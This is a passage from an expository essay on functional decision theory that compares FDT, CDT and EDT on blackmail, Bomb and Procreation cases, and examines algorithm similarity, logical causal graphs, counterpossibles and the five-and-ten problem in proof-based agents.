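Whether she pays therefore depends entirely on whether she forgets, and she forgets only inside her hypotheticals. Outside them, she still knows where she is, and she needs that knowledge to tell which output she is choosing.

An updateless theory evaluates the agent's response to an observation using the beliefs she had before the observation. Updateless decision theory is named for this feature. A theory can be updateless without using interventions, and in the comparison by MacDermott and colleagues, an updateless version of EDT also took one transparent box. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation, but they say this makes no difference in the problems they discuss.

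Hebbar goes further and recommends that an FDT agent never update on observations. His reason comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters toss a fair coin, then wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She can't remember any earlier awakening. Many people think she should raise her probability of tails to 2/3 when she wakes, since tails produces twice as many awakenings.

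Suppose that each time she wakes, she can accept a bet that pays her $1 on tails and costs her $3 on heads. If she always accepts, she loses fifty cents per experiment on average, because she wins $2 half the time and loses $3 the other half. If she regards her decision as settling what she does at every awakening, she counts both wins on tails. If she has also raised her probability of tails to 2/3, she values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, and accepts it. She has then counted the second awakening twice, once in her probabilities and once in her winnings. If she leaves the probability at 1/2, she correctly declines.

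Hebbar thinks it unfortunate that FDT and EDT both need this restriction. He also allows that someone could reject the whole approach and say that the hitchhiker should pay only if she has committed herself, or has already adopted a policy of acting as if she had.

### A letter about termites

An agent who can forget a rescue or a full box may seem able to wish away any bad news. A problem called XOR blackmail, from Soares and Fallenstein, shows why she can't. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

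- She has no termites, and she will pay.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. Suppose it arrives. Should she pay?

Say that the chance of termites is 1%. Her two possible policies have these results:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter arrives | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
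| Refuse if the letter arrives | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

An FDT agent refuses to pay, because paying costs her an extra $990 on average and never saves her house from termites. The letter has two causes, the termites and her predicted response. When she sets her output to "pay", she also changes the predicted response, and so the cases in which the letter arrives. Her output doesn't affect the termites, so their probability stays at 1% whichever output she considers.

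An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because she knows that either she has termites or she will pay, but not both. She is certain that, conditional on paying, her house is sound and she loses $1,000, and that, conditional on refusing, it is infested and she loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she pays even if she knows herself perfectly, so the tickle defence can't help her. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that the case shows EDT is fatally flawed. Her probabilities are correct, but she pays to get good news about a fact that her policy doesn't influence.

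A causal decision theorist also refuses, because paying won't remove any termites. She and the FDT agent disagree only about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose both have termites and have received the letter. The causal decision theorist says that if she had paid, she would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent says that if her algorithm had returned "pay", the letter would never have come and the termites would still be there.

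Moving the intervention to an algorithm node can also mislead the agent if she keeps everything she has observed. Suppose she cuts the arrows into the node and sets the output to "pay", but still conditions on the letter's arrival. With that output, the letter would have been sent only if the house had no termites, so she infers that it has none, and she pays. This is the same pattern as the two restaurants, where clearing one kitchen makes the other more suspect. CDT avoids the problem because the letter isn't an effect of her physical act.

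An agent who forgets the letter will refuse whether or not she cuts the arrows into her decision. Hebbar shows where cutting them makes a difference with a variant that has no letter. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't upstream of her survival in the logical graph, so she keeps the $10 if she cuts the arrows, but burns it if she leaves them in place and conditions. Hebbar doubts that an agent who never updates on observations could end up in this position. He finds it unclear which operation is better, though his own formulation of FDT cuts the arrows.

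### Refusing a blackmailer

CDT and FDT give the same advice in XOR blackmail but disagree about an ordinary threat. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, and this gives the blackmailer a reason to target them.

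An FDT agent refuses, even with the threat in front of her, if the blackmailer is accurate enough. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs the agent $900 on average, and paying costs her $1,000. If the error rate rises to 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% for the higher rate, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.)

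In Schwarz's version of the blackmail problem, paying $1 once would save the agent from ruin. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the agent will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. FDT tells her to refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this advice is insane. He replies that she is being blackmailed, and that not being blackmailed is "not something you can choose".

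If his case puts ruin at $1,000,000, FDT gives this advice only when the blackmailer misjudges refusers less than once in a million times.

The two sides also measure success differently. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do much better, but among everyone who might receive one, those who would refuse do better because they receive so few. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the cases where FDT does worse are either impossible or much rarer than the cases where it does better. Schwarz answered that such cases are possible because his predictors are fallible, and that a fairer test compares the theories across many decision problems "no matter how these problems came about".

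In XOR blackmail, people who receive the termite letter and pay lose $1,000, while those who receive it and refuse lose $1,000,000, so a simple comparison favours EDT. To get the answer he wants from his test, Schwarz has to compare people whose houses are in the same condition. This holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, which is how CDT itself compares options. Yudkowsky and Soares's measure isn't neutral either, because it gives weight to situations that the agent knows she isn't in.

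### Bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the objection more general. He proposes that an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should take the one with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle in a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that she would take Right. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* specifies that the prediction was about what she would do on seeing the bomb, that the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and that she is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her again.

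CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. If her output on seeing a bomb is "Left", there will almost certainly be no bomb, and she can take Left for free. If it is "Right", there will almost certainly be a bomb, and she will have to pay. FDT would recommend Right only if she valued her life at more than about $100 trillion trillion.

Defenders of FDT accept that an agent who takes Left in front of a real bomb will die, but they reply that her policy saves $100 in nearly every case. They compare her to a gambler who has lost an extremely favourable bet. Unlike that gambler, though, she can still save her life by paying $100. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* bases its defence on the subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. The essay that specifies the error rate describes FDT's advice as keeping a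 commitment to one's past self, which would explain why she shouldn't pay. But she may never have made such a commitment, and a critic can ask why she should die for one she only would have wanted to make.

The case also depends on her complete confidence in the predictor. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000 and had initially allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor was a fraud who placed bombs by tossing a coin. A policy of taking Left would then cost her 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500 on average, while a policy of taking Right would cost about $100, so FDT would recommend Right. FDT therefore doesn't recommend burning to death in any situation a person is likely to meet, but this doesn't answer MacAskill, because his principle is supposed to hold in every case.

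Because the predictor ran a simulation, she might also wonder whether she is the simulation. A commenter quoted under Schwarz's post defends FDT similarly by suggesting that the person facing the blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version of the agent. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and can't make himself hypothetical. If she might literally be a simulation, her choice could have the ordinary causal effects that Neal describes. But that wouldn't support FDT's advice to an agent who knows she is real, which is the case MacAskill's objection concerns.

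The dispute is about whether the agent should ignore outcomes that her observation rules out. MacAskill holds that once she sees the bomb, only outcomes consistent with its being there matter. Supporters of FDT disagree, because her response to seeing a bomb also influences whether she sees one. They assume that the best response is the one with the best average outcome across all the cases it affects. MacAskill and Schwarz reject that assumption when the agent already knows which case she is in.

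### Procreation

In the problems so far, FDT's supporters can at least say that their policy does better on average. Schwarz's Procreation is meant to remove that defence. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be miserable than not exist. If FDT's output were "don't have children", his father would probably have had none, and the man would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. CDT recommends not having them, because his choice now cannot affect whether he was born.

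Like the full box, the son's existence is an observation downstream of the output he is choosing. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor examined the agent, whereas here the father decided before there was anyone to examine. Giving the son a different disposition would therefore have no effect on the father. An engineer who wanted the son to have a good life would build him to follow CDT, and Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

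The commenter who defended FDT replied that the story is inconsistent. If the father made himself miserable for the same reason, he must have believed the same about the grandfather, and so on back through the family. The line must begin with an ancestor whose parent did not follow FDT. That ancestor had no such reason to have children, so the line would have ended with him.

This reply works only if everyone's beliefs are true. An ancestor who wrongly believed that his father had followed FDT would have had the same inputs as his descendants, and would have made the same choice. That makes the story consistent, but Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about FDT's performance doesn't apply to it, because the claim covers only agents with accurate beliefs. Schwarz's son could have accurate beliefs about his father if the father's situation was only similar to his own, but then FDT's advice depends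 on whether two slightly different inputs count as the same decision.

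## Which processes share an algorithm, and how a logical graph could be drawn

FDT takes as given a graph that determines whether the father's choice and the son's count as the same decision. To draw this graph, an agent has to know which physical processes run her algorithm, or something close to it, and which way the arrows point between computations. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends FDT but accepts that a full statement of the theory needs an account of how similar two algorithms are.

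### Recognising the same algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise her own algorithm in an opponent whose program is in a different language, or whose code someone has deliberately scrambled. A comment under *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an essay of 2026 that attacks the theory, shows how she might do it in an easy case. Two twins play the prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. The first twin's program is in the programming language C. The second twin's program is in an invented language that swaps C's capital and small letters. The first twin reasons as follows:

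1. She supposes that her program cooperates in the red room. A step-by-step record of the computation would then end in "cooperate".
2. If she exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout this record, it is still a correct record of her program running. So her program would also cooperate in the blue room.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates too.

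The same steps show that if her program defects, so does her twin's. She therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates. (The second step assumes that her program has no special rule about red or blue.)

She doesn't have to decide whether the two programs are "the same algorithm", because she uses only a proof that their outputs match. In harder cases she may not find such a proof. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same outputs. She could run both programs on the one input that matters, but she would have made her decision by the time her own finished. Without a proof, she needs a probability that the outputs match.

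MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no fact of the matter about which algorithm a machine runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. For 2 + 2, the first displays 4 and the second −4. If people there read the minus sign as we do, their calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, which is a different algorithm. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, it does ordinary addition in another notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines favours either reading, and that the same is true of a predictor's simulation. Whether FDT recommends taking one box or two would then depend on how somebody chose to read the simulation's symbols.

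The calculators don't support that conclusion. Suppose a predictor's simulation prints "both" when the agent would take one box, and "one" when she would take both. We can say that it runs her algorithm in an odd notation or that it runs a reversed algorithm. Under either description, one-boxers find box B full if the predictor fills it when the simulation prints "both", and two-boxers find it full if the predictor misreads the printout and fills it when the simulation prints "one". The agent needs to know how the box's contents vary with her output, and that doesn't depend on what we call the simulation's algorithm.

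*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, also from 2026, builds a version of the theory on this kind of reply. It counts two functions f and g as isomorphic if there is a relabelling r of the inputs and a relabelling s of the outputs such that

s(f(x)) = g(r(x))

for every input x that the relabelling covers. With MacAskill's calculators, r leaves each sum as it is and s reverses the sign. A match can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond to low offers in the same way and have nothing else in common. An agent who follows this version looks for matches between her own decision-making and other parts of the world. She acts on a match only if she expects to gain more than she would by following CDT, and otherwise she follows CDT.

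Allowing relabellings does not answer MacAskill's other argument. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if one can map its physical states onto the algorithm's. Many such mappings are possible, so each process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing a different economy too, even though the economy is irrelevant to her choice.

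*Pragmatic FDT* replies that nobody has proposed a plausible match of this kind that an agent could use. That is true, but a better answer explains why most such matches wouldn't count. Someone who constructs a mapping after seeing what the economy did can make it fit anything, but can't use it to infer what the economy would have done with a different input. The agent needs a mapping that she can choose in advance and that still works on inputs she hasn't tried. The economy will almost certainly fail this ordinary empirical requirement.

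So MacAskill may be right that no fact settles which algorithm a machine runs, but FDT can be applied without such a fact. It still requires facts about which outputs vary together. Tests on new inputs provide only part of what FDT requires, because its counterfactuals are about what would change if an algorithm gave a different output on the same input.

### Predictors with only a rough model

Many predictors contain nothing like a translation of the agent's program. MacAskill describes one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Another predictor has painted the transparent box green because green is the agent's favourite colour. MacAskill says that on the most natural reading, FDT agrees with CDT in these cases and recommends taking both boxes. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was meant to motivate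 it.

Several commenters on his essay accept this advice, since nobody becomes Scottish by taking one box. One suggests that a weak connection might remain. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale that affects how they reason about the boxes. If one of these Scots had reached a different conclusion, the others in that tenth might have too, and the statistics for Scots would have been different, though perhaps not by enough to alter the prediction.

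*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* asks how anyone could measure such partial connections. The measure can't be how often two choices agree, because an FDT agent would then take one box against a predictor who only checks for a gene that goes with two-boxing. Counting only correlations between algorithms doesn't help. The essay imagines a lesion that is harmless in itself and an algorithm that, if it finds the lesion, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is correlated with another algorithm's output, but refraining from smoking would do her no more good than in the original story.

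A follower of FDT can answer that the checking algorithm influences her choice and not the reverse. This is sensible, but it relies on the direction of an arrow in the graph, which we can't infer from the correlation.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. He imagines a series of cases in which the physical process that determines the box's contents gradually becomes more like a predictor. Somewhere in the series, FDT switches from taking two boxes to taking one, although almost nothing has changed. A commenter replies that any theory that picks the best option will sometimes switch like this. If the price of one hotel slowly rises past the price of another, a traveller's choice changes suddenly.

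The comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees. *Pragmatic FDT* weights each possible match by the probability that it is real. Suppose the agent gives a credence of q to the predictor's process matching her output perfectly, and otherwise treats the contents of the box as independent of it. The advantage of taking one box is then:

q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

As with the hotels, her choice switches when q passes 0.1%, where the two options are equally good. But if each process in the series either ran her algorithm or didn't, and she knew which, the advantage would jump from −$1,000 to $999,000 at a single step. Using q avoids the jump, but she can be uncertain about whether a process runs her algorithm only if there is a fact about whether it does.

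### Testing a logical intervention

Another comment on MacAskill's essay points out that CDT also takes its graph as given. This is true, but causal decision theorists can say how they would check theirs. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Both are clear enough when the variable is an agent's act. Researchers can randomly assign acts to similar agents, just as they could assign decision rules, but they have to do it from outside the problem, so that a predictor could not have foreseen the assignments. EDT needs even less, because its followers can observe what similar agents do and how well they fare.

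Researchers can measure an algorithm's output by running the program, but they can't intervene to change it. They can load a different program into a machine or damage its circuits, but neither makes the original program return something else on the same input. Every correct run gives the same output, so a trial would have no comparison group. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say how its followers could learn what they need to know, even in principle. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It needs no interventions, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

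Physical experiments can come close to what FDT needs, and the twins show where they fall short. Suppose that researchers build many pairs of machines that run a cooperative program, then choose half the pairs at random and install a program that defects. They could do this in two ways:

- If they replace the program in the first machine only, that machine's payoff rises from 2 to 3.
- If they replace it in both machines, the first machine's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

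Nobody disputes either result. But neither experiment shows which replacement an agent should have in mind when she considers defecting.

Predictors are easier to test. *Pragmatic FDT* recommends randomised trials to find out whether a predictor responds to people's decision-making or to something superficial, such as a gene. Researchers could assign different decision rules to people with the same gene and see whether the predictions change. If the predictions change, FDT has the connection it needs to recommend taking one box. But the change would be a physical effect of the decision rule, so an agent who intervened on her disposition would also take one box.

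The commenter who compared the two theories' graphs doubts that physical structure is always easier to learn than logical structure. If a robot repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, its opponent would cooperate whenever it did. The robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls both players than to work out that they run on separate computers.

What the robot learns depends on how it picks its trial moves. If both copies use the same pseudorandom sequence, their moves always match. If each copy uses its own source of physical noise, their trial moves are unrelated, and the robot learns that its act doesn't influence its opponent's. Only the second method is a proper randomised trial, but it removes the dependence that the robot would need to notice to follow FDT.

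Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, agrees that there is no method for discovering these dependencies. He suspects that no single graph is right for every purpose, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs get them the most utility in typical problems. The twins would complicate this training too, because a machine that adjusted its graph while its twin kept cooperating would get more utility by defecting, but two machines that adjusted together would get more by cooperating.

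### Which way the arrows run

An agent who knew which outputs go together would still have to work out the direction of the arrows. The owners of MacAskill's foreign calculator could say that ours works out the sum and then reverses its sign, just as it seems natural for us to say about theirs.

Direction matters a great deal when a predictor has only a rough model of the agent. Suppose the model's output matches hers 90% of the time, whichever she chooses. If an arrow runs from her output to the model's, her options score:

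- Output "one box": 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Output "both boxes": 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

But perhaps the predictor looks at a few features of her program that influence both her output and the model's. When she sets her output, she cuts the arrow leading to it from those features. The probability that box B is full then stays the same, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The correlation between her output and the model's can be as strong in this graph as in the first. FDT's supporters object when CDT makes this kind of cut among physical events, but here FDT makes it among computations.

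Hebbar thinks that some logical facts do influence others in a definite direction. He proposes to define the direction by conditional independence, as one can for physical graphs. For example, someone who has worked out neither the thousandth digit of π nor the thousandth digit of √2 will treat the two digits as independent. But once she learns that their sum is 10, she can work out either digit from the other. Independent causes of a common effect behave the same way, as in the example of the two restaurants and the food poisoning. In a graph of only the two digits and their sum, the arrows should therefore run from the digits to the sum.

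The method fails if we replace the sum with a slightly different fact. Suppose she asks whether the first digit is even, whether the second digit is even, and whether those two answers are the same. She gives each answer a probability of 50%. Any two of the three answers are independent, and any two determine the third. Her beliefs are symmetrical across the three facts, so they don't show which one depends on the other two.

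The direction of the arrows at an algorithm node is similarly hard to determine. Two twins' printouts are independent given their program's output, which fits both a graph with arrows from the output to each printout and a chain from the first printout through the output to the second. Adding another variable can settle the direction. Suppose a fault might make the first machine print "defect" whatever its program returns. The fault is independent of the program's output, but an observer who sees "defect" on the first machine and then discovers the fault has less reason to think that the program returned "defect". So the fault and the output are both causes of the printout, and the arrow runs from the output to the printout.

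Hebbar accepts that independence can be consistent with several graphs, but expects real problems to include enough variables to decide between them. That is plausible for machines because they can break. An agent who wanted to know whether her output influences a rough model's output would have no such faults to use, since arithmetic doesn't break. She would have to rely on further mathematical facts, and might not find any that help.

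She also needs to know which facts are independent. The simplest of the three methods Hebbar considers is to use the agent's own beliefs, since an agent with limited computing power needs probabilities for logical facts anyway. This works only if she doesn't already know the facts. Someone who knows both digits and their sum gives all three a probability of 1, and a fact with probability 1 is independent of everything. If she does know them, she would have to forget them or return to an earlier state of mind, and Hebbar has no specific method for this.

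He also suggests using a logical inductor, an algorithm that revises its probabilities for mathematical claims as it computes. Its earlier stages record the probabilities it assigned before it had computed the answers. Someone would still have to choose which stage to use. At an early stage, the probabilities may not yet reflect that one program is a translation of another, and at a late stage, the inductor may already have computed what both programs return. The stages in between might not all support the same graph.

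Hebbar's other proposal, which doesn't require ignorance, compares the arguments for two facts. These can include heuristic arguments, which make a claim probable without proving it. The facts are dependent if their arguments share information. Loosely, this means that a proof of one fact would help someone write a proof of the other.

### Measuring shared information

Information theory has a way to measure what two objects share without using probabilities. The complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits one saves by describing them together:

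I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

The choice of programming language affects these quantities, but only by a limited amount that doesn't grow with the length of the strings.

Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf used this measure in 2010 to extend causal graphs from random variables to individual objects. It takes many cases to establish an ordinary correlation, but a single pair of long essays with the same mistakes is enough to suggest copying. Their algorithmic Markov condition holds that, given the shortest description of its direct causes, an object shares no further information with anything except its own effects. Complexities then add up over the graph, much as probabilities multiply in the ordinary case:

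K(all the objects together) = sum of K(each object | its parents)

To see how the measure applies to the twins, suppose that each program is a million bits long and that no shorter program prints it:

| Strings compared | Complexity of each | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one program | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Two unrelated programs | About 1,000,000 bits | About 0 bits |
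| "Cooperate" and "cooperate" | A few bits | A few bits at most |
| "Cooperate" and "defect" | A few bits | A few bits at most |

The measure easily detects copied source code. But two strings can't share more information than the simpler one contains, and a choice between two acts needs only a 0 or a 1. Changing the programming language could change the values in the last two rows by more than the difference between them. The measure is therefore almost useless for telling whether the twins' outputs match.

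Using a long series of choices, which could contain more information, wouldn't solve the problem. Complexity doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run, so anyone with the twins' source code and inputs can describe all their choices briefly as the program's output. Given the code, the twins' choices share no further information, so the algorithmic Markov condition holds without an algorithm node. For the same reason, complexity doesn't measure the uncertainty of someone who knows the code but hasn't run it.

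It also misses machines that reach the same result independently. If humans and aliens each wrote out the first million binary digits of π, the two strings would share very little information, because a short program can print those digits. That is reasonable for detecting copying, since neither group needed to copy, but it doesn't help FDT, which counts both strings as depending on the same computation.

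Hebbar's proposal avoids part of the difficulty by comparing arguments instead of outputs. The argument that a program returns "cooperate" may take millions of steps, even though its conclusion is one bit. But if the measure ignores running time, a short program can find a proof of any provable claim by trying every possible proof in order. The proof it finds is barely more complex than the claim, so two such proofs share little more than their claims do. Here the claims describe the twins' code and inputs, so the measure again detects only similarities in those.

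The looser version, about whether one proof would help someone write another, does better because it takes effort into account. It still needs a rule for choosing among the many arguments for a single fact. Mutual information is also symmetric, so one would have to compare three or more facts to find the direction of the arrows. Hebbar would want to check that the resulting graphs match his intuitions.

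### Correlations that survive a change of source code

We get a more practical criterion by taking the point of view of someone designing the agent. A prediction then depends on the agent to the extent that it would stay correlated with her acts no matter what source code the designer gave her.

Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and a predictor bases its predictions on eye colour. A designer can break the correlation by giving a blue-eyed agent a program that takes one box, so the prediction doesn't depend on her program. Now suppose instead that the predictor has watched the agent play similar games. It has no copy of her program, but her earlier moves came from that program. If the designer had given her a different one at the start, both her moves and the prediction would probably have been different. The criterion therefore counts some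 rough predictors as depending on the agent's program, whether or not they run her algorithm. Researchers could test whether a predictor meets it by assigning source code to agents at random.

It also avoids supposing anything impossible, as does the variant of FDT in which the agent supposes that she runs a different function. Kocurek arrives at much the same variant by reading "the agent's decision algorithm" as whatever algorithm she happens to run.

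However, no imperfect predictor passes the test for every possible program. A designer could write a program that takes one box in all the earlier games and both boxes in the last one. How far a correlation survives depends on how likely the designer is to choose such a program. Small edits to the agent's code might preserve a correlation that a complete rewrite would destroy.

New source code may also change what the agent does in other problems. Schwarz raises this issue for FDT itself, asking whether an agent who supposes that her algorithm gave a different output in one problem can hold fixed its outputs in others. If she can't, she might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Similarly, a designer who makes an agent take one box might also change how the agent responds to blackmail, and would have to decide whether to count that effect. The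 criterion is harder to apply to human beings, since nobody can replace a person's source code.

The twins are a more serious problem. If the designer changes only one twin's program, the correlation disappears, and selfish twins defect, as they do under updateless CDT. To preserve the correlation, she has to make the same change in both machines, which she can do if she installed both programs herself. But if the second machine runs a translation of the program, or if aliens built it, she must already know that the two machines run the same algorithm.

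## Reasoning from a false claim about what an algorithm outputs

FDT requires the agent to suppose that her own program, unchanged and run correctly, returned an output it mathematically could not return. Philosophers call a conditional that begins with such a supposition a counterpossible. The supposition is logically inconsistent, unlike the supposition that a miracle broke the laws of physics.

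People use some counterpossibles without difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein give an example about P = NP, the conjecture that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. It seems right to say that the encryption protecting the internet would fail if P equalled NP, and it would still seem right if somebody proved that P does not equal NP. An agent needs conditionals like this about her own program, but she can't use standard logic to decide which ones to accept.

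### Why every such conditional comes out true

Suppose a program returns "cooperate" on a certain input. Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, permits this argument:

1. The program returns "cooperate". (This is a fact, which anyone can check by running it.)
2. The program returns "defect". (This is the supposition.)
3. Either the program returns "cooperate" or the agent gets $1,000,000. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement is true if either part is true.)
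4. The program does not return "cooperate". (This follows from line 2, since the program returns only one thing.)
5. The agent gets $1,000,000. (This follows from lines 3 and 4.)

The same steps would prove that she gets nothing. A contradiction implies every statement, which logicians call the principle of explosion. If the agent judged defecting by what she could deduce from it, she could assign it any payoff.

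She can't avoid the problem by ignoring line 1 and keeping the rest of arithmetic. If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, then 7336 would equal 3159. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0, and dividing by 4177 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by a million then shows that $1,000,000 is the same as $0.

Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which relies on the nearest possible worlds, has a similar result. If the first part of a conditional holds in no possible world, the conditional counts as true by default. So if my program returns "defect" in no possible world, "if my program returned 'defect', I would get 3" and "if my program returned 'defect', I would get 1" are both true.

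Lewis's account is still useful in ordinary causal reasoning. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) uses it to define when one event is an actual cause of another, without interventions. But the paper interprets counterfactuals through the similarity of possible worlds, and there is no possible world where a program returns the wrong output on a correct run.

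An FDT agent who already has a graph doesn't face an explosion, because she changes one variable and recomputes only what lies downstream, without asking what else follows logically from her supposition. But she first needs a way to construct the graph, and some hoped that formal proofs could be used instead.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure called proof-based UDT. It takes two programs as input. E is the environment, which computes an outcome, and A is the agent inside it, which computes an action. The procedure uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that is strong enough to reason about programs:

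1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take the first outcome on the list.
3. For each action in turn, check whether PA proves "if A returns this action, E returns this outcome".
4. If it does, return that action and stop.
5. If no action passes, move to the next outcome and repeat the check.
6. If the list runs out, return the action that comes first in the alphabet.

Here "if … then" has its ordinary logical meaning, so the conditional is true whenever its first part is false.

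Unlike the graph-based version, this procedure doesn't require anyone to identify the agent's copies. If the environment contains a second machine running a translation of her program, a proof about the outcome has to take that machine into account. In the twins case the search goes like this, assuming that PA can't prove which action the agent will take:

| Outcome sought | Action checked | Does PA prove it? |
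|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperate | No, because the twin would cooperate too, giving 2 |
| 3 | Defect | No, because the twin would defect too, giving 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Yes, so the procedure returns "cooperate" |

No computer could run this procedure in general. If a proof doesn't exist, a search for it might never end, so the procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that says whether any given program will eventually stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical method for finding it.

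The definition fails in a simple case. Suppose an agent can choose High, Med or Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Its program is a single instruction to return Low. To find the agent's best available action, the procedure first searches for one that leads to 3. If it checks Med before High, it tests whether PA proves "if A returns Med, E returns 3". PA easily proves that A does not return Med, so by explosion it also proves the conditional. The procedure therefore returns Med, although the best action is High.

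If it had checked High first, it would have given the right answer, but only by luck. The same fault can occur whenever PA can prove that the agent won't take some action.

A simple remedy is to ask what would happen if a different program, such as one that always returns High, took the agent's place. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, accepts that this correctly evaluates actions when only the agent's action matters. He sets it aside because he wants to understand agents that use logic to recognise copies of themselves.

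### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also make this mistake about itself. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the rules of the problem. In a model by Vladimir Slepnev, the agent looks for a proof of how much money each action would get it, then takes the action that gets it more. One would expect it to prove that taking the $5 bill gets it $5 and taking the $10 bill gets it $10.

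Benson-Tilsen shows how it can instead take the $5. The derivation uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. It also assumes that the agent knows the order in which it searches, and that it would find any proof that the $10 bill pays $0 before a proof that it pays anything else. The argument, which takes place inside PA, is:

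1. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then it is provable that the agent does not take the $10.
3. By explosion, it is provable that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0.
4. The agent finds that proof first. It also finds the proof that the $5 bill pays $5.
5. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.

So PA proves that if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5. The agent then finds the proof that the $10 bill pays $0 and takes the $5.

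None of the agent's proofs contains an error. The conditional about the $10 bill is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take that bill, and the agent doesn't take it because it proved the conditional. Checking the proofs more carefully therefore wouldn't help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside after checking them. A malicious source can still mislead this agent with a valid proof.

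Causal decision theory handles the choice between the $5 and the $10 correctly. The agent sets its act to "take the $10", follows the arrow to the payoff, and calculates $10, no matter how sure it was that it would take the $5. The problem arises for theories that treat a supposed action as another premise to reason from. Their supporters accept that risk because an agent can also use premises about its program to infer what a twin or predictor will do.

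### Why the best outcome has to come first

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that Benson-Tilsen describes as "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent considers payoffs, it checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. This would make the proved statement false, so as long as PA proves only truths, no such proof exists. Without one, the agent can't use explosion to derive arbitrary claims about what the action would yield.

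The rule works, but it prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Benson-Tilsen doubts this is satisfactory and isn't sure an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule.

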